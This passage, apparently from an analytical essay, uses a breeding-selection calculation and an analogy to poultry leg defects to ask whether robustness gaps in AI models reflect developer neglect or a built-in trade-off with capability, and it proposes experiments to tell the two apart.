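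A simple calculation shows how to measure a conflict. Suppose a developer tries 100 recipes and keeps the best. Among the recipes, capability and robustness each follow a bell curve, and r is the strength of the opposition between them, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If choosing by capability alone raises capability by G standard deviations, it lowers robustness by r × G. If the developer instead gives robustness just enough weight to keep it at the average, then

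capability gain = G × √(1 − r²)

This is because the developer can now use only the differences in capability that are unrelated to robustness. The best of 100 recipes is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so G = 2.51.

| Opposition (r) | Change in robustness if ignored | Capability gain if robustness is held steady | Capability gain given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.51 | 0% |
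| 0.24 | −0.60 | 2.43 | 3% |
| 0.5 | −1.25 | 2.17 | 13% |
| 0.9 | −2.26 | 1.09 | 56% |

Neeteson and colleagues report a genetic correlation of 0.24 between weight and leg defects in one group of Aviagen's birds. With a correlation that weak, ignoring legs does noticeable harm, but preventing the harm means giving up only 3% of the gain in weight, so the harm is a result of neglect. At a correlation of 0.9, there would be a real conflict, because the developer would have to give up more than half of its progress to prevent the harm.

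The calculation assumes that the developer can measure both traits exactly. Real tests are less precise, but the difference between 3% and 56% is large enough to show up despite considerable measurement error. The calculation suggests three experiments, and the table lists their expected results.

| Experiment | If the cause is neglect | If resources are short | If there is a built-in link |
|---|---|---|---|
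| Add robustness to the release criteria without raising the budget | Capability gains barely slow | Capability gains slow considerably | Capability gains slow considerably |
| Do the same with a much larger budget | Capability gains barely slow | Most of the slowdown disappears | The slowdown remains |
| Reward one kind of robustness and measure another that nobody rewards | The unrewarded kind hardly changes | The unrewarded kind declines | The unrewarded kind changes only if the two are linked |

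Existing research suggests that models lack some kinds of robustness because developers neglect them, and others because they conflict with speed or accuracy. Qi and colleagues removed most of one weakness in Llama 2 with 256 examples and little loss of helpfulness, which suggests neglect. Multi-step adversarial training of image models takes much longer than the single-step kind and reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs somewhat, which suggests a conflict. Developers on a tight schedule may therefore be able to add some kinds of robustness with little extra work but lack the time for others.

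Researchers could run the first experiment on small models without any company's help. They would train 100 models with different recipes and the same amount of computing power, then pick one winner by benchmark score alone and another by benchmark and robustness scores together. Because a winner's score is partly luck, they would rerun both winning recipes with new random seeds before comparing them.
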